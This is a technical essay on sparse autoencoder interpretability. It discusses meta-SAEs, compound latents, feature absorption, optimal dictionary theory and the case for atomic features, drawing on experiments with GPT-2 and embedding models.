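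The case for calling "science" simpler must therefore rest on something else, possibly reuse. A researcher can partly describe 49,152 latents with 2,304 meta-latents, and the same "science" direction helps describe Einstein, Newton, "physics" and many more. This makes meta-latents a compact vocabulary, which is a reasonable sense of "simpler". But a small vocabulary may be compact because it blurs distinctions that the model makes, and a coarser description of a latent need not be one of its parts.

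Bart and colleagues think meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than SAE latents, but they warn that a meta-SAE may learn common combinations of combinations, because training rewards it, like an ordinary SAE, for using one entry to represent things that occur together. They also don't expect that repeatedly training meta-SAEs on meta-SAEs would lead to ever more atomic units.

### The rule for when a latent is active

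A latent has an encoder rule for when it activates as well as a decoder direction, and the meta-SAE decomposes only the direction. Pearce, a joint first author of the forum post, draws a similar distinction in *All of Michael Pearce's Comments + Replies*, although he was discussing a different problem with SAEs. He describes the encoder as giving a "specific" meaning and the decoder a "broad" one that may overlap with other latents. The encoder can be more specific because it leaves out activations that the SAE can better attribute to other latents.

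In the coloured shapes example, a "blue square" latent should be active exactly when an input is both blue and square, so its parts determine both its direction and when it should be active. An Einstein latent also looks like a compound, and its direction may include "German" and "science", but its meta-latents don't determine when it should be active. Johann Encke, a nineteenth-century astronomer, was a German scientist whose name starts with E, but the latent should be inactive on text about him.

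One defence of the meta-SAE is that it decomposes a latent's decoder direction, the part that affects what GPT-2 does next. GPT-2's later layers never receive the latent's strength, which the SAE's encoder computes. They read the activation vector, which the SAE approximates by adding up decoder directions. If the Einstein latent adds something along GPT-2's "German" direction, a later layer that reads this direction can use it, regardless of how the encoder activated the latent. So a meta-SAE could reveal parts in what a latent contributes even if the latent remains an indivisible detector. A researcher who wants to know whether a text mentions Einstein would have little reason to replace the Einstein latent.

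### Editing Tokyo toward Paris

The most direct evidence that GPT-2 uses the parts separately comes from what Bart and colleagues call an informal case study in the forum post. They adapted a task from Ravel, a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can change a language model's facts about a city, such as its country or language. They chose Paris, Tokyo and Cairo because the names and the relevant facts are all single tokens. GPT-2 Small seldom completes sentences about these facts well, so they compared the log-probabilities of three possible answers instead of generating text.

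The SAE with 49,152 latents has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. In the whole-latent edit, the researchers set the Tokyo latent to zero and the Paris latent to the strength it has on text about Paris, at every token position. For the finer edit, they used the meta-SAE's decomposition of the two latents, with labels written by hand:

| Meta-latent | Tokyo | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| References to cities | Yes | Yes |
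| Names starting with T | Yes | No |
| References to Japan | Yes | No |
| Endings of the form "-i*o" | Yes | No |
| The letters "-us" | No | Yes |
| French cities and regions | No | Yes |
| Features of Romance languages, such as accents | No | Yes |
| Capital cities | No | Yes |

They then rebuilt the Tokyo latent's direction without some of its meta-latents, added some of those from Paris, and rescaled the result. The best-known edit removed city references, names starting with T and references to Japan, and added the Romance-language meta-latent. These are the log-probabilities for prompts about Tokyo, rounded to two decimals:

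| Attribute | Answer | Unmodified | Whole-latent edit | Meta-latent edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | −11.15 | −19.30 | −12.29 |
| | France | −16.93 | −9.99 | −13.27 |
| | Egypt | −21.71 | −17.69 | −19.02 |
| Language | Japanese | −9.56 | −14.14 | −12.21 |
| | French | −16.40 | −9.86 | −10.87 |
| | Arabic | −16.50 | −13.13 | −13.95 |
| Continent | Asia | −12.41 | −14.61 | −13.14 |
| | Europe | −14.85 | −13.31 | −14.38 |
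| | Africa | −17.02 | −13.96 | −15.98 |
| Currency | Yen | −11.20 | −13.24 | −13.27 |
| | Euro | −14.97 | −12.35 | −11.50 |
| | Pound | −15.48 | −13.00 | −13.86 |

The unmodified model ranks the right answer first every time. The whole-latent edit changes all four answers to those for Paris. The meta-latent edit makes French and the euro the top answers but leaves Japan and Asia unchanged.

The absolute values are strangely low. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens would give "Japan" a log-probability of −10.8, which is higher than the unmodified model's −11.15. The post does not explain this. Comparing answers to the same prompt is still meaningful if whatever lowers the values affects all three answers equally.

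A lead of 1 in log-probability means that one answer is about 2.7 times as likely as another. The leads of the Tokyo answer over the Paris answer show how narrow the result is:

| Attribute | Unmodified | Whole-latent edit | Meta-latent edit | Meta-latent shift as a share of whole-latent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 5.79 | −9.32 | 0.99 | 32% |
| Language | 6.84 | −4.28 | −1.34 | 74% |
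| Continent | 2.44 | −1.30 | 1.25 | 32% |
| Currency | 3.77 | −0.89 | −1.77 | 119% |

Before the edit, GPT-2 assigned Japan over 300 times the probability of France, and afterwards less than three times. The edit moved the country lead by 4.8, almost as much as the 5.5 by which it moved the currency lead. Japan stayed ahead largely because the country lead was larger than the currency lead to begin with.

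The edit is still more than a weak version of the whole-latent swap. If each lead changed in proportion to the size of the swap, a partial swap would change the country first, at 38% of full strength, and the currency last, at 81%. The meta-latent edit changed the currency and kept the country. This is evidence that portions of a city latent have different effects, although GPT-2's response to a partial swap may not be proportional. Bart and colleagues did not report a partial swap, the natural comparison.

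They found the edit by trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents. Choosing freely among Tokyo's four and the four found only in Paris gives up to 256 edits, and these produced only four patterns of change:

| Attributes that changed | Removed from Tokyo | Added from Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | None | All four meta-latents found only in Paris |
| Language and currency | Cities, T names, Japan | Romance languages |
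| Country, language and currency | Cities, T names, Japan | "-us" |
| All four | Cities, T names, Japan | French cities and regions |

There are fifteen possible patterns in which at least one attribute changes. No edit changed the country, language or continent alone, and each successful pattern includes the changes in the one before it. If the meta-latents were independent controls for separate facts, the researchers should have been able to produce more of the fifteen patterns. Because they chose the successful edits after seeing the results, the same edits would need to work on other cities before anyone could rely on them.

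The labels, even clear ones, also predict the meta-latents' causal effects badly. The "-us" meta-latent makes GPT-2 place Tokyo in France, though "Paris" ends in "-is". Bart and colleagues elsewhere describe the meta-latent as an "-us" sound, and suggest that Paris is almost the only major capital with this ending. They find their own explanation unsatisfactory, especially since the edited latent no longer includes the meta-latent for cities. The edit after which GPT-2 still places Tokyo in Japan removes the meta-latent for references to Japan. GPT-2 must get that information from another source, perhaps other latents, the unedited early layers or the remaining "-i*o" meta-latent.

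The published results cover one city pair in one direction, with four prompts, one meta-SAE and a small model. Cairo appears only in the alternative answers. Bart and colleagues measured only the attribute answers, so the edit might have damaged GPT-2's predictions on other text. They also don't report an edit with random directions of the same size for comparison. These limits are hard to reconcile with the claim in the post's summary that meta-latents allow more precise interventions than SAE latents.

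Even a perfect edit would show only that GPT-2 responds when a researcher changes one portion of a latent, not that GPT-2 uses that portion separately on ordinary text. Better evidence would be a feedforward block or attention head that responds to the Romance-language direction in the same way whether that direction comes from the Paris latent, the Rome latent or a French word.

### Two views of what it means for a concept to have parts

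Some of the dispute comes from the word "part". Bart and colleagues borrow two views of conceptual structure from the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis (1999). On the containment view, a complex concept made up of other concepts "literally has those other concepts as proper parts". On the inferential view, a complex concept has a privileged relation to other concepts, usually a disposition to infer them. For example, on the inferential view, someone who thinks of Einstein is ready to infer that he was German, but the concept of Einstein need not contain the concept of Germany.

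The vector sum suggests that the Einstein latent contains the "German" direction, since the reconstruction includes some of that direction, in a fixed proportion, whenever the latent is active. If latents do contain others in this way, it makes sense to call some more atomic than others, and researchers can hope to arrange them in a hierarchy with the simplest at the bottom. Bart and colleagues say they sympathise with this view when they describe latents as more or less atomic.

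On the inferential view, the Einstein latent's meta-latents would be concepts that GPT-2 tends to move to from Einstein. The relation could go both ways, as between Einstein and physics. Bart and colleagues suggest that latents and meta-latents might then be nodes in a graph with cycles, without a strict order from simple to complex. The Einstein latent could have many meta-latents and still be atomic, since a concept does not contain everything that follows from it.

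The Tokyo experiment gives the inferential view some support. None of the five meta-latents for Paris is about money, yet adding the Romance-language one and removing three of Tokyo's made the euro the top answer. If the labels are roughly right, the currency is not a part of the Paris latent, and GPT-2 seems to derive it from other information, such as a link between Romance languages and the eurozone. However, the "-us" result is a reason not to trust the labels too much, and Bart and colleagues do not commit to either view.

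A latent can also contain a concept that the language model inferred from another. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, so if an early layer recognises Einstein and a later one infers that he was German, the activation vector at layer 8 may include both directions. Training an SAE there would favour combining them in one latent. Comparing layers could help to separate the steps. If Einstein's own direction appears first and the "German" direction appears only some layers later, GPT-2 has inferred the nationality, and the compound latent at layer 8 includes the result of that inference.

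## Why the training objective rewards compound latents

The sparsity penalty is lower when one compound latent fires than when two simple ones do, so an SAE can learn compound latents from a network whose own features are all simple. Even if the Einstein latent is a blend of several directions, the blend may therefore come from the SAE's training rather than from GPT-2.

### What a compound saves

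If two features have perpendicular unit directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ and are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$. An SAE with one latent per feature reconstructs this vector with two strengths of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. An SAE with a single latent in the direction $(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b})/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it with one strength of $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the compound latent gives the lower loss.

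*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that TopK rewards compound latents too, because each one frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

The coloured shapes that Leask and colleagues use as an illustration show what happens as a dictionary grows. Suppose that every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, each at strength 1, that all nine combinations are equally common, and that the six feature directions are perpendicular. With the bias at zero, each of these dictionaries reconstructs every input perfectly:

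| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| The same six and "blue square" | 7 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| "Blue" replaced by "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" | 8 | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| All nine combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

An ordinary encoder can compute all of these strengths. For "blue square", it adds the strengths of blue and square and subtracts 1, which leaves a positive score only if both are present. The saving in the second row requires the "blue" and "square" latents to be inactive on blue squares. In the last row, none of the six features has its own latent, although the inputs are still made up only of these features.

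The number of possible compounds limits this incentive. Twenty colours and twenty shapes need 40 simple latents but 400 compound ones, and in a dictionary of limited size those compounds use up latents that could represent rarer features. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, an early forum post on the problem, argues that an SAE can still learn compounds instead of rarer features. Till's example is a dictionary of three latents trained on a network with two common features and a rare one. The SAE might learn one latent for each common feature alone and a third for the two together, leaving out the rare feature.

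We can calculate from the loss when this would happen. Suppose all strengths are 1, the directions are perpendicular and $\lambda = 0.2$. Using the third latent for the compound lowers the loss by about 0.107 on each input where the common features occur together. Leaving out the rare feature raises it by 0.81 on each input where that feature occurs. Using the latent for the compound is therefore better if the common pair occurs at least 7.6 times as often as the rare feature. Frequencies in language normally differ by far more than that, so an SAE could have compounds and missing features for the same reason.

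Till also offers a different explanation for feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematics and physics texts, and suggested that the true features might be even finer. Till suggests that the network may instead have one feature for "the" and one for each subject, and that the SAE learns their combinations. A wider dictionary would then have room for more specific combinations, such as "the" in topology.

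### Toy networks with known features

Anders, Neo and colleagues tested the argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), using a network whose features they knew. The network had two hidden dimensions and two sets of two features, and each input had one feature from each set. There were four features and four possible pairs, so representing the pairs took no more latents than representing the individual features. The network arranged its features in a cross, with the two members of each set pointing in opposite directions.

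Across a range of learning rates and penalty weights, SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the same cross turned by 45 degrees, with each arm halfway between a feature from one set and one from the other. Adding a penalty on similar directions did not help, because the turned cross's arms are as far apart as the original's.

The L1 penalty explains only some of these results. If the two strengths on an input are always equal, turning the cross lowers the average penalty by 29%. If they vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, turning it lowers the penalty by only 6%, because an input with unequal strengths needs two arms of the turned cross. Yet the SAEs learned compounds more consistently in the independent case, which surprised the researchers.

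In a further test, three quarters of the inputs had only one feature. The turned cross needs two latents to reconstruct a single feature, with a penalty of 1.41 instead of 1, so the true features should now give the lower average penalty. More SAEs found the true features, but not reliably. Training can apparently settle on compounds even when simple latents would give a lower loss. Anders and colleagues expect the true features to return when the sets are larger, because each pair would then be rare, but they did not test this.

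### What an optimal dictionary must look like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever the data. The loss is the L1 loss with decoder directions of length one. The strengths can take any nonnegative values for each input, without an encoder to compute them. At an optimum, no small change to the strengths can lower the loss. For each latent $i$, this implies

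$$\left(1 - \cos\theta_{ij}\right)_j \in \text{conv}\left\{ \left(\frac{f_j(\mathbf{x})}{\bar{f}_j}\right)_j : f_i(\mathbf{x}) = 0 \right\}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the decoder directions of latents $i$ and $j$, $\bar{f}_j$ is the average strength of latent $j$ over all inputs, and conv is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed points. Each input on which latent $i$ is inactive gives a list of the other latents' strengths, each divided by that latent's average. The condition requires some weighted average of these lists to equal the list of values $1 - \cos\theta_{ij}$.

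For a single pair of latents that are sometimes both inactive, the condition reduces to

$$1 - \cos\theta_{ij} \le \max_{\mathbf{x}:\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) = 0} \frac{f_j(\mathbf{x})}{\bar{f}_j}$$

If the two directions are perpendicular, the left side is 1, so latent $j$ must at some point reach its average strength while latent $i$ is inactive. Rare, independent features easily meet this condition, because each is sometimes strongly active without the other.

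Suppose that two latents form a hierarchy, with one representing "dog" and the other "labrador", so that "labrador" is never active when "dog" is inactive. The right side is then zero, and the condition holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, meaning that the two latents have the same direction. Any other pair of directions is unstable, because some small change lowers the loss.

A calculation by Jin and colleagues shows what that change is. Let "dog" and "labrador" be perpendicular features that both have strength 1 on a labrador, and let the "labrador" latent take over a share $\alpha$ of the dog direction. The L1 penalty on labradors becomes

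$$(1 - \alpha) + \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$. Nothing holds the change back, because the "labrador" latent is never active on an input without a dog. If it were, it would add some unwanted "dog" there, and the "dog" latent could not cancel it, since strengths cannot be negative.

Splitting and absorption both remove the instability by making the latents mutually exclusive. With splitting, the "dog" latent disappears and each breed gets a latent that includes the dog direction. With absorption, the "dog" latent stays but becomes inactive on labradors, and the "labrador" latent includes the dog direction instead. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with one leftover category, in this case dogs that are not labradors.

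A smaller dictionary does not avoid the problem. Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that a dictionary leaves out. If an optimal dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for "labrador", the more general "dog" latent has to be a compound that includes some of the labrador direction, even if the two features are perpendicular.

### Absorption in language models

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "absorption" for cases where a latent for a general concept is inactive on some inputs that have the concept, because more specific latents supply its direction instead. Absorption is hard to notice because the inputs that activate the general latent most strongly all fit its description. Finding the exceptions requires checking inputs on which the latent should be active.

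Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy case with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, without changing how often feature 1 occurred. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned a blend of both directions. The latents for the two independent features stayed correct.

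The researchers looked at spelling in Gemma 2 2B as a real case. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents seems to represent "starts with S", but it is inactive on the word "short", which has its own latent. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, to measure how much of the S direction the "short" latent contains. Its cosine similarity to the probe's direction is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

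They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because they count a case only if the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

Reducing sparsity does not necessarily stop an SAE from mixing features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE with too low an L0 blends correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and that one with too high an L0 finds other solutions that also blend them.

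Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple hierarchy. Their proof shows only that one dictionary has a lower loss than another, so training might still stop at the worse one. Dorrell's result is stronger in this respect because it rules out the hierarchical dictionary even as a local optimum, where small changes would no longer lower the loss.

### A check on GPT-2

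Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using the kind of web text the SAE was trained on. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. Dorrell found no violations among the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents, or among the 77 million pairs at a cutoff of 0.2%.

To confirm that a dictionary can fail the test, Dorrell applied the same SAE, unchanged, to other layers of GPT-2:

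| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pairs | 146 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of variance unexplained | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.38 |

Violations also appeared when the layer stayed the same but the text changed. There were none on English Wikipedia, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, when a latent for words such as "as" and "like" is active on the original text, a latent for foreign words in English prose is nearly always inactive. In French text, the foreign-word latent is active almost everywhere, and the latent for "as" and "like" is active only when the foreign-word latent is.

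The number of violations does not measure distance from the training data very well. Layer 10 has only three, although the SAE's reconstruction there is worse than always predicting the average activation. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 violating pairs share one latent, which is active on every early token in a passage. At layer 8, it is active on 6% to 38% of those tokens. A few latents that are active nearly all the time can therefore produce most of the violations.

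The pairwise test is also easy to pass. If a latent is active on 0.5% of tokens, its typical strength when active is about 200 times its overall average. The left side of the condition cannot exceed 2, so one token with "labrador" active and "dog" inactive is normally enough to pass. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that strict hierarchies are absent among the more active latents, as the theory predicts, but looser ones could still be common. Dorrell also ran a stricter test on groups of up to 100 latents and found no violations on the original text, though the search covered only a small sample of groups.

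### Where growth would stop

If an input activates any two latents with different directions, a new latent that points straight at that input can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller total activation strength. With enough latents, the same argument applies to every input. Dorrell, drawing on older work in dictionary learning, concludes that with unlimited width there is an optimal dictionary that gives each data point its own latent.

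Growth can end sooner if data points share rays. A ray is a straight line that starts at the decoder bias and runs in one direction. Points on the same ray differ only in strength, so one latent can represent them all.

Growth also ends when the remaining errors are small enough. Suppose that the dictionary leaves an error $\mathbf{r}$ on some input, and add a latent that points along $\mathbf{r}$ and has strength $g$ on that input alone. The squared error and the added penalty come to

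$$\|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - \left(2\|\mathbf{r}\| - \lambda\right)g + g^2$$

This is below $\|\mathbf{r}\|^2$ for some positive $g$ only if $\|\mathbf{r}\|$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. Once no input has an error above $\lambda/2$, adding another latent cannot lower the loss. Inputs within $\lambda/2$ of the bias need no latent. (Dorrell defines $\lambda$ as half the penalty weight used here, so the limit in that notation is $\lambda$.)

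Under this rule, the dictionary in the coloured shapes example stops growing once it has the compound latents. The L1 penalty makes each strength $\lambda/2$ too small. With simple latents for "blue" and "square", the error on a blue square is $\lambda/2$ in each of two perpendicular directions, or about $0.71\lambda$ in total, so adding another latent lowers the loss. With a "blue square" latent, the error is exactly $\lambda/2$ and growth stops. The optimal dictionary has nine latents, one for each ray in the data, rather than one for each of the six features. If the strengths of colour and shape varied independently, each ratio between them would be a separate ray, and nine latents would no longer be enough.

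*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that on toy data with two round clusters and no finer structure, even 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best two over a wide range of penalty weights.

Real SAEs are far from the unlimited case because they have far fewer latents than data points. Rare features and compounds must share those latents, and a wider dictionary is likely to gain some of both. A real encoder also cannot set the strengths freely for each input, and Dorrell's results cover only the L1 penalty. Some theorists have proved that SAEs recover the true features under other assumptions, such as extreme sparsity. But nothing in the L1 objective itself limits a growing dictionary to one latent for each simple feature.

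### Compound latents as evidence about the network

If SAEs learn compound latents from networks with simple features, finding a compound in an SAE reveals little about the network. The Einstein decomposition and the many-to-one groups found by stitching are evidence against treating an SAE's latents as a list of atomic units, but they don't show whether GPT-2 has atomic features that the SAE merged.

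The simplest dictionary is also not necessarily the one the network uses. A later layer might combine colour and shape in a neuron that responds only to blue squares. The earlier layer's activation vectors could still be exactly the same as in a network that reads colour and shape separately. An SAE trained on the earlier layer has no information about how later layers use these vectors, so its dictionary cannot distinguish the two networks.

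Experiments on later processing can provide evidence that a compound latent contains a separate feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent's contribution on the word "short", Gemma's ability to name the word's first letter fell more than when they removed the contribution of any other latent. When they took the S direction out of the latent and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So in this task, the part of the "short" latent that Gemma uses is the general S direction, which the SAE's main "starts with S" latent supplies for most other words. This is better evidence for a separate feature than the Tokyo edits, because the researchers identified the direction in advance with a probe and showed that the latent's effect depended on it. However, the experiment covers only one latent and one spelling task, and it does not show that "starts with S" is itself atomic.

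## The case that atomic features exist

A network may have atomic features even though an SAE trained on it contains compound latents. Peng and colleagues make the fullest case that it does. In an October 2026 paper, they assume that atomic features exist, derive what SAEs of different sizes should then learn, and test the predictions on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorems. The open questions are whether the assumptions fit real models and how much the tests support them.

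### The postulate

Let $f(x)$ be the vector of $d$ numbers that a model computes for a text $x$. The postulate is that

$$f(x) = A\,z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

The columns $\mathbf{a}_i$ of $A$ are the $M$ atomic directions, each of length one. $z_i(x)$ is the strength of atom $i$ in the text $x$. Strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any text. For a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, the active atoms might include tennis, each player, England and a decisive win.

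The formula looks like an SAE's decoder, but it is a claim about the model itself, and it leaves no room for error or noise. The directions must also satisfy a lower restricted isometry condition. For some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$\|A\mathbf{v}\| \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\| \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

This means that no combination of up to $2K$ atomic directions comes close to cancelling out, so each vector has only one sparse description. If $z$ and $z'$ both described the same vector, their difference would have at most $2K$ nonzero entries and $A$ would map that difference to zero. The condition allows this only if $z = z'$.

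The condition is compatible with superposition. For a fixed $K$, random directions meet it with high probability if $d$ grows in proportion to the logarithm of $M$. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the same three researchers proved that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read each feature linearly.

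### Why the atoms would be unique

Suppose someone proposes a rival dictionary with $m$ directions and at most $k$ active per text. It also reproduces $f(x)$ exactly for every text and meets the isometry condition, with $2k$ in place of $2K$. If the atoms' strengths vary enough, the first theorem leaves the rival few options:

- It cannot have $k$ below $K$, however many directions it has.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, it is the atomic dictionary, except perhaps for the order of the entries.
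- If $m$ is less than $M$, then $k$ is at least $2K$.

So a dictionary that is even one entry short must use at least twice as many features on some text, though the average could rise much less.

The smallest example has $K = 1$ and three atoms in a plane, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Every input lies along one of the three, so a dictionary containing all three atoms needs only one latent per input. A dictionary with two directions can match at most two of the atoms, and it needs both latents to reconstruct inputs along the third.

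The proof links each atom to the directions in the rival dictionary that are needed to express it. If the rival dictionary uses fewer than $2K$ features per text, Hall's theorem on matchings shows that each atom can be paired with a different one of these directions, so the rival dictionary has at least $M$ directions.

A further theorem covers larger savings. For almost every choice of atomic directions, a rival with $m$ directions (more than $d$) needs

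$$k \ge 1 + (d - 1)\,\frac{M - m}{M}$$

With $d = 3{,}072$, a dictionary that is 10% smaller would need at least 309 active features on some texts.

### What the conditions exclude

The isometry condition rules out a dictionary that contains a compound alongside all of its parts. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are perpendicular atoms and $\mathbf{c} = (\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b})/\sqrt{2}$, then

$$\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} - \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{c} = 0$$

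In the coloured-shapes dictionary, the directions for "blue", "square" and "blue square" cancel completely, which the condition forbids whenever $K$ is 2 or more. This dictionary therefore cannot be an atomic dictionary or a rival to one. The theorem leaves it out of the comparison without showing that it is worse than the six simple features, although the L1 penalty favours dictionaries of this kind.

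A compound can stay if it has some content of its own. If $\mathbf{c} = (\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{u})/\sqrt{3}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a third perpendicular direction, then $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} - \sqrt{3}\,\mathbf{c}$ has length 1 instead of 0, and the condition holds for $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ with $\gamma$ up to about 0.43. An Einstein latent could coexist with "German" and "science" because its meta-latents leave much of it unexplained.

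The uniqueness theorem also requires the strengths to vary freely, which Peng and colleagues call $K$-richness. For every set of $K$ atoms, the strengths that occur must not fit inside a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. The coloured shapes fail this test because blue and square always occur at strength 1 each, so their strengths lie on a single line in a two-dimensional space. This lets the nine-compound dictionary describe every input with one latent instead of two, which the theorem would otherwise rule out. If the strengths varied independently, each ratio of blue to square would need its own compound.

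Richness is a demanding idealisation because it requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together, including two colours on one shape. No finite collection of texts can be $K$-rich when $K$ is 2 or more, because a finite number of points lies on a finite number of lines. For real models, it is more useful to ask whether strengths vary so much that covering the data with compounds would take a very large number of them.

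### The recovery principle

Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than there are atoms, and they reconstruct imperfectly. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case under four assumptions:

- Every text has exactly $K$ active atoms.
- Whenever one atom is active, each other atom is absent with at least some fixed probability.
- The active strengths are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a joint density between two positive bounds.
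- The SAE uses at most $K$ latents per text, meets the isometry condition, and has an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. The SAE recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

$T(m)$ is the combined frequency of the atoms that would be left over if the dictionary held the $m$ most common ones. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered if its frequency is much higher than $T(m)$. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same texts. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

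If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the number of guaranteed atoms grows at least in proportion to $m^{1 - 1/\alpha}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. With $\alpha = 2$, quadrupling the dictionary size doubles the guaranteed number.

The constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$, but in the published proof it grows so quickly with $K$ that it exceeds $10^{3000}$ at $K = 32$, the smallest setting in the experiments. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a dictionary of realistic size unless the leftover atoms almost never occur. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and suspect that a better proof would improve it.

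Their simulations support that suspicion. They generated vectors in 512 dimensions, each a sum of exactly 8 out of 4,096 known atoms, and trained SAEs of several sizes on them. The SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem suggests, even when the number of active latents was somewhat wrong. With the right number and $\alpha = 1.6$, about 95% of each smaller dictionary's latents had a counterpart with a similar activation pattern in every larger one. The simulated data satisfy the postulate by construction, so the experiments are needed to test whether it holds for language models.

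### Latents that persist as dictionaries grow

The embedding models are Google's gemini-embedding-2, which produces 3,072-dimensional vectors, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which produces 4,096-dimensional ones. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million embedded texts, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. They call a latent persistent if one-to-one matching pairs it with a latent in every larger dictionary at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

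About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries persisted through all five larger sizes. The figures for three sizes, with a comparison between Gemini SAEs that differ only in their random seed, put this in context:

| Latents | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched in a retrained SAE of the same size, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
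| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The headline figure comes from the most favourable of the three sizes. But much of the shortfall may have little to do with size. At 32,768 latents, 52% of latents fail to persist as the SAE grows, and about 46% have no match even in a retrained SAE of the same size. At 512 latents, chance differences between training runs explain much less of the shortfall, and growth itself seems to replace many latents.

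This is compatible with the stitching results, which showed that many latents of a larger dictionary are new. Most of a smaller dictionary's latents can persist and still make up a small share of a larger one. The 2,974 Gemini latents that persist from the 4,096-latent dictionary would make up only 2% of the largest dictionary.

The theory also predicts that common latents persist more often, and they do. In the dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one from the same dictionary about 80% to 92% of the time. The association is weaker in the smallest dictionaries. It could also arise because common latents get more training examples, so any method should estimate their directions more reliably.

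More seriously, the theory does not predict how much persistence to expect. Because $C$ is unknown, a persistence of 30% would have been as consistent with the recovery principle as 70%. The result is evidence against the view that larger dictionaries replace everything in smaller ones, but only modest evidence for atoms.

The 0.7 threshold is also lenient, since an even blend of two perpendicular atoms would count as a match for either. Peng and colleagues took the threshold from Paulo and Belrose, and other papers use it too, including *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Measured by activation patterns instead of directions, persistence at 4,096 latents was 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron, so the finding does not depend on cosine similarity alone.

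### Agreement across training data and models

If an SAE recovers the most common atoms, two SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 16,384 latents and five training sets. Two sets came from separating Wikipedia-based sources from the rest, two came from dividing the sources at random, and the fifth contained all the sources. Depending on which two sets were compared, between 26% and 59% of latents had a match.

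For comparison, they ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched across training sets, and the median was 1%. SAE directions depend less on the training data than PCA directions do.

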